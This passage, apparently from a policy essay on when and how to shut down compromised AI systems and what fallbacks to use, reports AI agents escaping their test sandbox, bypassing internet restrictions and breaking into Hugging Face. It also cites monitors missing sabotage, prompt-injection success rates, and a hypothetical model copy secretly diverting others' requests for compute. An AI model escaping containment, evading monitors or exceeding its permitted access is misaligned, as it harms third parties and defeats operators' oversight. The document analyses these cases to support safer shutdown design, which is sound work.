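The bank could also pause the system while the test runs. If the pause costs $s$, pausing is better than continuing when $p$ is above $s/(s+h)$. The pause adds a cost only when the system is sound, because the bank would have had to stop a compromised system anyway. With a pause that costs 2 million dollars and theft of 50 million an hour, the threshold is just under 4 percent. A short pause is a good choice when the harm from stopping builds up slowly, as a queue does, but it helps much less when even a brief stop can leave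 an action half done.

Some failures happen too fast for operators to deliberate, and the time it takes to arrange a meeting can matter more than what the meeting decides. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a study of how developers could restrict or withdraw a model after release, gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost it 440 million dollars in under an hour in 2012.

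### When nobody knows the probability

The security team needs a basis for its 5 percent estimate. A bank can estimate how likely a common kind of fraud is by counting past cases, but nobody has a comparable record for a new model that may have acquired unintended goals, so two competent people's estimates could differ by a factor of ten.

A range of estimates can still be enough to decide. If the team's estimates run from 3 to 30 percent, the bank with a fallback should shut down, because even the lowest estimate is above its 2 percent threshold. The bank without a fallback has a threshold of 10 percent, which falls within that range, so its team must first agree whether the true figure is above or below 10 percent. A fallback is therefore useful even to people who distrust all the numbers, because it can remove the need for a precise estimate.

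Another approach ignores probability and compares regrets. If the bank shuts down a sound system, it regrets $S$. If it leaves a compromised one on, it regrets $H - S$, the net harm it could have avoided. To minimise its worst regret, the bank should shut down whenever $S$ is less than half of $H$. With $S$ at 50 million dollars and $H$ at 500 million, it would shut down at the slightest suspicion and hardly ever process a payment. The same happens if $H$ is treated as practically unlimited, because the probability threshold for shutting down then falls towards zero. The bank therefore has to make some judgement about how likely a compromise is.

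The detector's accuracy is uncertain too. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes tests of Anthropic's automated monitoring for sabotage by its own models. The monitor missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. If the bank's detector caught half of all compromises instead of 90 percent, the absence of an alert would lower the probability of compromise from 5 percent to 2.7 percent, which is still above the shutdown threshold with a fallback. The absence of an alert is even less informative if an attack is designed to avoid the monitor.

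An intelligent opponent can also exploit the shutdown rule. A thief who wants the bank's fraud detection off could plant signs of a compromise so that the bank shuts it down. A lower threshold makes this trick easier, but a good fallback makes it less rewarding because the bank stays protected after the shutdown.

### Colonial Pipeline shut down first

In May 2021, criminals used ransomware to lock computers on the business network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down its whole pipeline, about 5,500 miles of it, without knowing whether the attackers could also reach the equipment that controls the flow of fuel. Joseph Blount, its chief executive, told a Senate committee the next month that an employee found the ransom note shortly before 5am and that staff had completed the shutdown a little over an hour later. Investigators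 later found no evidence that the attackers had reached the control equipment.

The pipeline stayed shut for about five days. Drivers bought fuel in a panic, and many filling stations in the south-east ran out. Most of this harm fell on people other than Colonial, so the company may have shut down more readily than if it had borne all of it. CNN reported, citing people briefed on the matter, that the company's billing system was out and that it worried about not being able to charge for fuel. If that worry strongly influenced the decision, the public went without fuel partly to protect Colonial's revenue. The shutdown may still have been right, because an attacker who could control the pumps and valves might have caused a spill or damaged the pipeline. The attackers had not reached those controls, but nobody could be sure of that at 6am, when the company had to decide.

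The pipeline would have benefited from a better degraded mode. In 2022 the federal pipeline safety regulator alleged that Colonial had not planned properly for shutting down and restarting by hand, and that this had made the national disruption worse. A company that can run its pumps manually, even at reduced volume, faces a smaller $S$, so the same precautionary shutdown does less damage to others.

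Colonial also paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, roughly half of which the Justice Department later recovered. The criminals' tool for unlocking the computers was slow, and Blount told Congress that the company also relied on its own backups. Paying tempted the company because the ransom was small compared with the harm of a longer shutdown. But the payment also rewarded the attackers and helped finance attacks on other people, a harm that Colonial did not bear.

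Most of this applies to AI systems whose shutdown causes harm, but a pipeline, unlike those systems, is safe once stopped and can stay stopped while engineers investigate.

### Being hard to replace is a form of power

Anyone who can end a shutdown can demand payment to do so. If an extortionist locked the bank's payment system, paying would be better for the bank than refusing for any demand up to 50 million dollars, or up to 10 million if the bank had its older program to fall back on. A supplier that threatens to withdraw a model has similar leverage over a customer with no alternative, and a developer that wants to avoid a government shutdown can point to the hospitals and banks that would suffer. People who depend on a model with unintended goals might also resist its shutdown.

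O'Brien and colleagues expected developers to become more reluctant to shut a model down as dependence on it grew. More people would use each model, and in more sensitive work, so customers, shareholders and possibly regulators would press the developer to leave it on. A shutdown might break customers' products and drive those customers to a competitor. They contrasted this with two early withdrawals. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for many people to build anything on it. These cases show that developers will withdraw a model quickly when $S$ is close to zero, but they are weak evidence about models that have been in use for years.

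OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that users can pressure an operator to restore a model it has removed. In August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had become attached to the older model's manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. By then, according to the company, only about 0.1 percent of users were choosing it each day.

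OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o after users protested gives some support to Sourbut's guess that emotional attachment could matter as much as economic reliance. It doesn't test the shutdown threshold, because OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with a newer product and was not responding to a suspected compromise. Restoring the model also had few downsides for the company. If OpenAI had believed that GPT-4o was dangerous, it might have ignored the protest or looked harder for reasons to think the model safe. The later retirement is easier to interpret because most users had moved to newer models by then, so withdrawing GPT-4o could do less harm.

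Small organisations may have the least bargaining power. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes Darren Guccione, the head of a security company, who says larger firms can invest in a range of models while smaller ones are more likely to depend on the same few. A small firm that loses its only model can do little except wait for the developer to restore it.

### What OpenAI stopped in 2026, and what it left on

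In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had warnings well before that. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service. The security team rebuilt the service and the tests resumed. By 8 July, agents had found a way back to the internet. The company began stopping the tests on 19 July, about a week after the break-in.

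A more obvious explanation for this delay than private incentives, which may also have contributed, is that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the agents' messages were, although colleagues had seen some of them weeks before. The rule assumes that whoever can stop a system also knows the best available estimate of $p$, but in a large company the people with the evidence and the people with the authority to stop the system can be in different teams.

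OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let them resume one by one as it made them safer. For two weeks after that, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI had separate evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. The company's Preparedness Framework, a written policy on dangerous capabilities, required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

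OpenAI says that the incident did not affect the functions or availability of its products, and work on customer-facing products continued during the August pause (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The pause mainly harmed OpenAI, which lost research time and had to do extra engineering. Experts told Forlini that the computing needed to investigate the attack had probably cost between 4 and 15 million dollars, but the total cost is unknown. The company deserves some credit for accepting a delay while competitors kept working. However, nobody's payments or medical alarms depended on an unfinished model, so $S$ was much smaller than it would have been for a shutdown of ChatGPT.

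OpenAI's decision not to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had already released, was more revealing. An internal research model was mainly responsible for the attack, but some agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for keeping the model available, because customers used it with safeguards that were missing from the tests. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise the surrounding computer systems, and found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. That would make $p$ much lower for customers than for the research runs.

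The same decision also protected OpenAI's revenue. A company that followed the rule carefully and one that cared only about income would both have paused the research and kept the product on, so we cannot use the episode to distinguish them. A useful test would be a case in which a product was very likely compromised, earned the developer a lot of money, and was used by essential services.

A later pause came closer to this. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's decision to pause all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it had validated a fix and tested the system further. *Inference* means running a trained model, which customers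 also do whenever they give an agent a task. It is unclear from the quoted statement whether the pause covered customers or only OpenAI's own use, which would have been the most important point for a hospital or bank that had built one of those models into its service.

### Deciding before the emergency

An operator that expects to hesitate can set a rule for automatic shutdown in advance. The bank, for example, can agree that the system will switch to the older program whenever the probability of compromise passes 2 percent, even if its managers would prefer to wait until it reaches 10 percent. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic triggers for failures that happen too fast for people to respond and for cases where a developer might be tempted to break a commitment. They would also keep manual triggers for problems that the automatic ones miss and for decisions that need careful thought.

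After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI adopted a rule that is partly automatic. It aims for its monitoring system to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Uncertainty now leads to a pause, where it would usually lead to more waiting. In terms of the earlier calculation, the company has decided that half an hour is about as long as the evidence is worth waiting for, at least for research runs that nobody outside depends on. Its stated goal is to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

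The September incident happened about a month after OpenAI announced the rule. According to Business Standard, the run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were then unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute limit applied to that alert, the response took five times as long. An automatic trigger that fails can be worse than none, because people may assume it worked. OpenAI therefore needs to tell reviewers both whether a run should have stopped and whether it has.

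Many operators could not act on a shutdown trigger even if they had one. ITPro cites a Kiteworks survey in which 79 percent of 459 security and compliance professionals lacked a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells data-security software and so has an interest in alarming its customers, but even half that share would be worrying.

False alarms are the main drawback of automatic shutdown. Suppose the bank runs its detector every day and the chance of a new compromise each day is one in a thousand. With a false-positive rate of 5 percent, it will get about 18 false alarms a year. Because real compromises are so rare, one alarm raises the probability of compromise to only about 1.8 percent. That is below society's threshold even with the older program as a fallback, so shutting down after every alarm would do more harm than good. For a single alarm to justify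 a shutdown, the detector's false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.8 percent without the fallback and below about 4.4 percent with it. A good fallback therefore lets an operator automate shutdown with a much less accurate detector.

O'Brien and colleagues also worry that staff who see too many false alarms start to treat all alarms as mistakes, and that customers lose service unnecessarily. They recommend a low threshold for mild restrictions and a high one for shutdown. The calculation supports this, since a restriction that disrupts little has a small $S$, although it may also prevent less of $H$. Gary Barlet, of the security company Illumio, told ITPro in a discussion of proposed laws on AI kill switches that regulators or developers could disrupt businesses and do economic harm if they trigger one too aggressively or without clear standards.

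OpenAI has told customers that its monitoring of Astra can mistakenly slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A person using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding product, may get a chance to review the action and continue, but if the request comes from another company's software, the task stops. Operators of essential services are likely to connect through such software, so their tasks would stop without a chance for review, often with nobody watching. OpenAI estimates that monitoring also uses computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference computing it monitors.

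Exempting the customers who would suffer most from a shutdown spares them that harm but leaves them exposed to the compromise. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that automatically suspends its model when more than 3 percent of responses are unsatisfactory, except for a short list of essential users. Those users keep their access, but about 15 percent of their responses have nothing to do with what they asked. One copy of the model, which a user has told to develop a universal antiviral drug, is secretly replacing other people's requests with parts of that task to get more computing power. In another of their scenarios, a developer rejects such an exemption because attackers could break into the exempt accounts. Essential users would not need an exemption if they had a fallback.

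A company can also change a trigger it set for itself. OpenAI's framework did slow Astra in August, three years after the company first wrote it. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by the middle of the month, OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. The company presented the changes as tightening its standards, and so far they include more monitoring and earlier safeguards. A company under financial pressure could use the same freedom to loosen its standards.

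That pressure was considerable. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that they had begun to disagree openly about pausing. Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. It may have been right about its own models, but each company could see that a pause might give the other a lead, and neither could hold the other to the same threshold.

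## What should take over when the AI is shut down?

An operator who suspects that an AI system is compromised can often restrict it and leave part of it running. If that is not enough, something else has to do the essential work. The most convenient replacement is usually another model from the same developer, but it may have the same fault.

### Restrictions short of shutdown

After releasing a model, a developer can limit who uses it, how often they use it, what it can do and what people may use it for, or shut it down. O'Brien and colleagues list 20 measures under these five headings. The measures work only while the developer controls access, so they are largely useless for a model that anyone can download.

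If the developer knows who is causing the trouble, it can block those accounts and keep serving everyone else. If it doesn't know, it can admit only customers on an approved list. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and people use the model to run agents that try to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it had already approved, such as emergency services and energy firms. It then contacts other safety-critical customers to discuss a fallback, though this would be better arranged before an incident.

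OpenAI already restricts users in this way for its models with the strongest hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may suspend access if suspicious activity passes a threshold. If a customer attaches a separate identifier to each of its users, OpenAI may block only the user concerned, after a human review and warnings. Otherwise the whole organisation can lose access, apparently for seven days unless support staff restore it sooner. If a company used one of these models to screen alarms for a hundred hospitals without attaching identifiers, the misuse of one stolen password could cut off all of them.

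Frequency limits keep the full model available, but for fewer requests. They work well against harms that need volume, such as mass disinformation, but an intruder on the hypothetical hospital ward may need to suppress only one alarm. If the limit were lower than the number of alarms, a queue would also build up as it would in a shutdown, though more slowly.

Limits on capability let the model keep answering requests but remove something it could do before. The developer can filter its outputs, reduce how much text it can consider at once, or stop it from setting its own sub-goals. The developer can also cut the model off from other software, a related measure that O'Brien and colleagues list under restrictions on use. The screening system on the ward could then still rank alarms but no longer mute a monitor. This would prevent some half-finished actions, but the system could still rank a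 dying patient's alarm last.

A ban on high-stakes uses cuts off hospitals and power companies but lets ordinary customers keep using the model, which is almost the opposite of an approved list. The ban makes sense if the model has become unreliable. If the danger comes from criminals who misuse the model, the ban badly harms users who weren't causing the problem. The developer can also offer narrower versions of the model, each for a particular application.

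A full shutdown can be more or less drastic. A developer can withdraw the model from the market, cut the power to the computers that run it, or delete it. The developer can also promise not to bring the model back without an independent review. A deleted model can no longer serve as a fallback for its successors.

### What each fallback preserves and costs

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and safety-critical customers agree on backups in advance and write them into their contracts. Their suggestions include an earlier model, ordinary software and human operators, but they give no starting times or costs. The table gives rough estimates for a service like the ward's alarm screening.

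| Fallback | What it preserves | Time to start | Cost of keeping it ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier version of the same model** | Nearly everything | Seconds if it is still running, hours or longer if the developer has to reload it | Low for the operator, but the developer must keep it on its servers |
| **Weaker model from the same developer** | Routine work, with more mistakes on hard cases | Seconds if the operator has already connected it | Low to moderate, for testing and spare capacity |
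| **Another developer's model** | Possibly nearly everything | Seconds if connected and tested, otherwise days or weeks | Moderate, for a second contract, separate prompts and repeated tests |
| **Fixed rules** | A narrow core of the work | Almost immediately if they run on site | Low, for occasional updates |
| **People** | Judgement, including on unfamiliar cases, but at low volume | Minutes if they are on shift, hours if they are on call | High, for wages and practice |

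An earlier version of the AI has the advantage that staff already know it, but the operator rarely controls whether that version still exists. Fixed rules could be as simple as sending a nurse every alarm for a stopped heart or for oxygen below a set level. They would still run if the internet connection failed, but they would miss a patient whose readings are all slightly abnormal in a way that an experienced nurse, or the AI, would recognise.

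The hospital can combine fallbacks. If its maximum tolerable interruption is ten minutes and extra nurses take forty minutes to arrive, calling them in is not enough by itself. But the rules could cover the first forty minutes, and the nurses could then look for patients the rules had missed. This assumes enough nurses are available and still know how to do the work.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that, for some decisions, relying on a fallback could be riskier than limiting the AI's role in the first place. They give the example of deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

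### How developers send requests to another model

Anthropic and OpenAI already move some requests from one model to another, usually because the request, rather than the model, looks dangerous. For example, when a safety filter declines a request to Fable 5, the request can go to Opus 4.8 instead. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, customers can set up similar switches for several other Claude models. They can let Anthropic choose the substitute or name up to three, which the system tries in order. The response names the model that produced it. Later requests in the same conversation normally go straight to the substitute for about an hour, so the customer doesn't pay for repeated refusals.

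Only a refusal triggers this switch. If the first model is overloaded or its server fails, the customer gets an error, so an operator that wants protection against an outage or a withdrawal must build its own switch. The substitute has a separate limit on requests, and if it has reached that limit, the customer gets the original refusal. Anthropic advises customers to reserve enough capacity on the substitute for the refusals they expect. A ward that reserved enough for ten refusals an hour would not have enough capacity if a faulty filter began to decline all 600 alarms.

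Operators could easily miss other problems. The system reports a refusal as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors will not detect it. An agent that passes work to other agents has to set up a fallback for each of them. Customers who submit requests in batches cannot use the automatic switch.

The choice of substitutes can also be limited. According to the documentation for a testing tool from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic permitted only Opus 4.8 as a substitute for Fable 5 when the page was written. The tool ignores the fallback setting when it accesses Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms.

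Developers differ on whether to ask the user before switching models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that Claude's own apps switch automatically by default for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If a user turns this off, the conversation pauses instead. OpenAI has tried both approaches. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company automatically sent high-risk requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI runs extra checks that can delay a response, and may offer the user a retry on a faster but weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna. It promises that this control will not switch models silently. A programmer may well prefer to be asked, but an alarm system running overnight has no user present to answer.

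### A backup that fails for the same reason

All these arrangements assume that the substitute is sound. Suppose that a backup fails 5 percent of the time for reasons of its own, such as an expired password. If those failures have nothing to do with what went wrong in the main system, the backup works 95 percent of the time when the operator needs it. But suppose that 30 percent of compromises also reach the backup. It then fails in all of those cases and in 5 percent of the rest, so its probability of failure is

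$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.05 = 0.335.$$

The backup now fails 33.5 percent of the time, almost seven times the 5 percent rate in its own record. In general, if a share $c$ of compromises reach the backup and it otherwise fails with probability $q$, it fails with probability $c + (1-c)q$. Reducing $q$ from 5 percent to 1 percent lowers the total only to 30.7 percent. Halving $c$ from 30 percent to 15 percent instead lowers it to about 19 percent. An operator in this position would gain more from a backup that differs from the main system than from a more reliable copy of it.

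Common-cause failure is even worse if the backup keeps running under an attacker's control. For the hypothetical bank in the previous section, theft through a compromised AI would do $500 million of harm, stopping all payments would do $50 million, and using the older rule-based program would do $10 million. Suppose that the bank's fallback is instead an earlier version of the AI. It also does $10 million of harm when it works, but 30 percent of compromises let the criminals steal just as much through it. Ignoring the backup's ordinary failures, switching when the probability of compromise is $p$ does expected harm, in millions of dollars, of

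$$10 + 0.30 \times 500p = 10 + 150p.$$

If the bank is certain that the AI is compromised, switching does $160 million of expected harm, over three times as much as stopping payments altogether. Switching is the best choice only when $p$ is between about 3 and 27 percent. The bank should leave the AI on below that range and stop payments above it. A fallback that shares the main system's weaknesses can therefore be useful when an attack is only vaguely suspected and dangerous when it is confirmed. The rule-based program would avoid this problem if the criminals could not reach it.

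### Do different developers' models fail together?

Buying the backup from another developer may not make it independent, because different models can make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford University's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They found correlated errors on both leaderboards, and also when they asked 20 models to rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions in 1,800 combinations.

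On HELM, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they did so 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent for random choice. After adjusting for the models' accuracy and, on Hugging Face, other characteristics such as architecture, having the same developer raised agreement by only 2.2 percentage points on HELM and 6.6 on Hugging Face. Most of the agreement therefore remains when the developers differ. More accurate models also agreed more, which is a problem for an operator that wants both its main system and its backup to be good.

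On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were directly related, so an operator could have bought one in good faith as a backup for the other.

These results measure shared mistakes, not how often an attack on one model would also affect another. Some of the agreement comes from the questions, because models that have little in common can still choose the same tempting wrong answer. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted the other models in their sample of 38, and measured only the agreement above that level. After this correction, models still tended to fail together.

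Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to find pairs that fail differently. They collected repeated responses from every model to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a file compressor. For responses $x$ and $y$, the distance is

$$\text{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}$$

where $C(x)$ is the compressed size of $x$ and $C(xy)$ the compressed size of the two joined together. If the responses share many patterns, joining them saves space and the distance is small. The researchers also adjusted for how often each model used particular characters, so that what remained reflected their order.

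Pairs that were further apart by this measure shared fewer mistakes on ten separate sets of questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, excess agreement averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different. When pairs were sorted by how similar their responses were in meaning, the most similar and most different pairs had almost the same excess agreement. The measure's association with shared mistakes is modest, with a partial rank correlation of −0.216 after adjusting for meaning and capability. I think an operator could use the method to narrow a list of backups, but it is far too weak to show that any one backup is independent.

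Different versions of an AI-written program also often fail on the same inputs, according to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Taking the majority answer from several versions improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the failures had been independent. Mixing models helped more than using one model repeatedly, but no mixture beat the best single model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends remeasuring independence whenever a developer updates a model, since vendors train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same base model. This repeated testing adds to the cost of keeping another developer's model ready.

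### The kind of compromise matters

If an intruder has stolen a password or access key, the model may still be sound, so the hospital could revoke the stolen credential, check what the intruder had changed, and keep using the same model through a new account. Switching to an earlier version that accepts the same credential would not keep the intruder out. Even fixed rules are unsafe on a server the intruder controls, because the intruder can edit them. The fallback therefore needs its own accounts, keys and administrators.

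Malicious input is a different problem because the fallback may read it too. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page so that an agent follows them instead of its user's. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 such attempts against 13 models. Attempts succeeded 0.5 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers knew more about the agent's task than they usually would in practice, so real attacks may succeed less often.

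The researchers found general attack strategies that worked across several developers' models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are. Dziemian and colleagues also published 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen but on none of the closed models, which their developers do not release for download.

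The direction of the switch seems to matter a great deal. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measured how often attacks that succeeded against one model also worked on others. The average was 82.5 percent for attacks that had succeeded against GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, and 39.1 percent for attacks that had succeeded against DeepSeek-R1. With these figures for $c$ in the earlier formula, and $q$ still at 5 percent, the backup fails about 83 percent of the time in the first case and 42 percent in the second. An operator that falls back from a resistant model to a less resistant one is closer to the first case. All of these models are from 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones.

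Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, so a weaker model is not always easier to attack. But an operator has no good reason to assume that its backup is safe. The operator may do better to stop the backup agent from reading outside material, or to use fixed rules that never treat text as an instruction. For example, an instruction hidden in a patient's notes would not affect a rule that only compares the patient's oxygen level with a threshold.

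If the training data was corrupted, an earlier version is safe only if the developer trained it before the bad data arrived, and the developer may not know when that was. A smaller model may have picked up the corruption by learning from the larger one's answers, and another developer's model may have picked it up from the same web pages. The studies of shared mistakes and malicious input do not measure this risk, so any estimate of $c$ would be mostly guesswork. Rules that people wrote without the model's help look much safer.

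The same caution applies to unintended goals, because models that a developer trained by similar methods may have similar goals. A weaker model may be less able to act on them. O'Brien and colleagues would let a developer withdraw earlier versions too if it is unclear whether going back to them would solve the problem. Another developer's model might be better, but its independence would be very hard to establish during an emergency. That would probably leave fixed rules and people to perform an essential function, even if they could provide only the minimum service level.

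### How Knight Capital's rollback made things worse

Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software failed in 2012, made its losses worse by restoring the earlier version after a faulty update, though doing so is usually sensible. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how.

Knight was installing new code on eight servers that sent customers' orders to the stock market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. The new code reused a flag, a marker on each order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and never tested the function again.

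On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept buying and selling because its mechanism for stopping no longer worked. Staff tried to find the fault while the system continued to trade. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Flagged orders kept arriving, so those servers began running Power Peg too.

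In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. The SEC put its eventual loss at more than $460 million, slightly more than the figure O'Brien and colleagues give. In its order, the SEC wrote that the rollback "worsened the problem" but did not say how much of the loss it caused. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying most of the findings (SEC, 2013).

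The old code was dangerous partly because the orders had changed. Staff restored one part of the earlier system but not the conditions in which it had worked. An operator could make the same mistake by restoring last month's AI model while keeping this month's prompts, data formats and connections to other software, a combination that may never have been tested. It would be safer to save, test and restore the model and these other parts together.

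Knight also had a chance to find the fault before the market opened. Its system sent staff 97 emails that morning with the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts. Once trading began, the firm could have disconnected the faulty system from the market, and the SEC criticised it for having no clear guidance on when to do so. Knight's customers could probably have sent their orders through another broker, but a hospital that restores the wrong version of its alarm screening may have nowhere else to send its patients. Its staff therefore need to know in advance which version they can safely restore.

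## How can control be handed over safely in the middle of a task?

Even a sound fallback can fail if it takes over too late, or halfway through an action the main system started. A driving instructor who brakes a metre from a wall at speed will still hit it. Engineers of aircraft and robot controllers worked on this problem long before language models existed. In their best-known solution, the fallback takes over while it can still keep the machine safe, even if the main system has not yet done anything obviously wrong.

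### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001) describes how to combine two controllers so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other, according to Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised. The *Simplex architecture* has an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch that puts one of them in control.

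Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* introduces the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove it for a faster one. They can run the faster program first, with a time limit, and allow it to rearrange the items but not to change, add or delete any. A short check then tests whether the list is in order. If the faster program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list. The result is always correct, whatever faults the faster program contains.

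Often nobody can tell whether a command to an aircraft is the right one, so Sha's method checks whether a simple controller could recover from it. When the advanced controller proposes a command, the switch predicts the state the aircraft would be in afterwards. If the simple controller could still keep the aircraft stable from there, the command goes ahead. If it might not, the switch rejects the command and the simple controller takes over. The advanced controller can therefore stay in control despite making many poor decisions, as long as the simple one could recover from each of them.

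Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the 777 should stay within the conditions in which the secondary controller could stabilise it.

The design works only if faults in the advanced controller cannot corrupt the simple one or the switch, and if the simple controller always runs on time. It must also keep working through every kind of fault the designers have allowed for. Many AI fallbacks would fail the first requirement, including the hypothetical hospital's fixed rules if they shared a server with the compromised system.

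### The recoverable region

A safe switch to the simple controller requires defining which states the system can still recover from. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as *admissible* if it satisfies every safety constraint and operating limit. The *recoverable region* is a smaller set of admissible states. If the simple controller takes over in this region, it can keep the system there. A car speeding towards a wall one metre away is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but it is no longer in a recoverable one.

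For a car that is approaching an obstacle, the boundary of the region is the stopping distance. At speed $v$, with a delay $t$ before the brakes act and a steady braking deceleration $a$, the car needs

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the car travels 10 metres before the brakes act and 40 metres while braking, so it needs 50 metres to stop. If the fallback can brake at only 3 m/s², perhaps because it controls fewer of the brakes, it needs about 77 metres. The weaker fallback must therefore take control about 27 metres earlier, when the main system may still be driving well.

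The switch also needs a margin because it checks the car's state only at intervals. If it checks every half-second, the car travels 10 metres between checks. It must therefore switch at about 60 metres with the stronger fallback and 87 with the weaker one, or slightly earlier if the main controller could speed the car up between checks. Designers commonly calculate the margin from the fastest the state can change and the time between checks.

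A weak fallback limits the main system even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose the car can detect obstacles only 50 metres ahead. With the weaker brakes and continuous checking, it could drive no faster than about 16 metres per second, because above that speed it could not stop within those 50 metres. An operator can respond to a weak fallback by switching to it earlier or by giving the main system less freedom, but both make the main system less useful.

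The hypothetical ward has no recoverable region when 600 alarms arrive an hour and the nurses can check only 200, because they would fall behind even if they took over with no alarms waiting. If fixed rules cut the alarms to 150 an hour, the nurses can clear a backlog at 50 an hour. They must then take over while no more than eight alarms are waiting to clear the backlog within the ward's ten-minute limit. The hospital would have to count those alarms at the monitors, because a compromised screening system could falsely report an empty queue.

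### Controllers that learn

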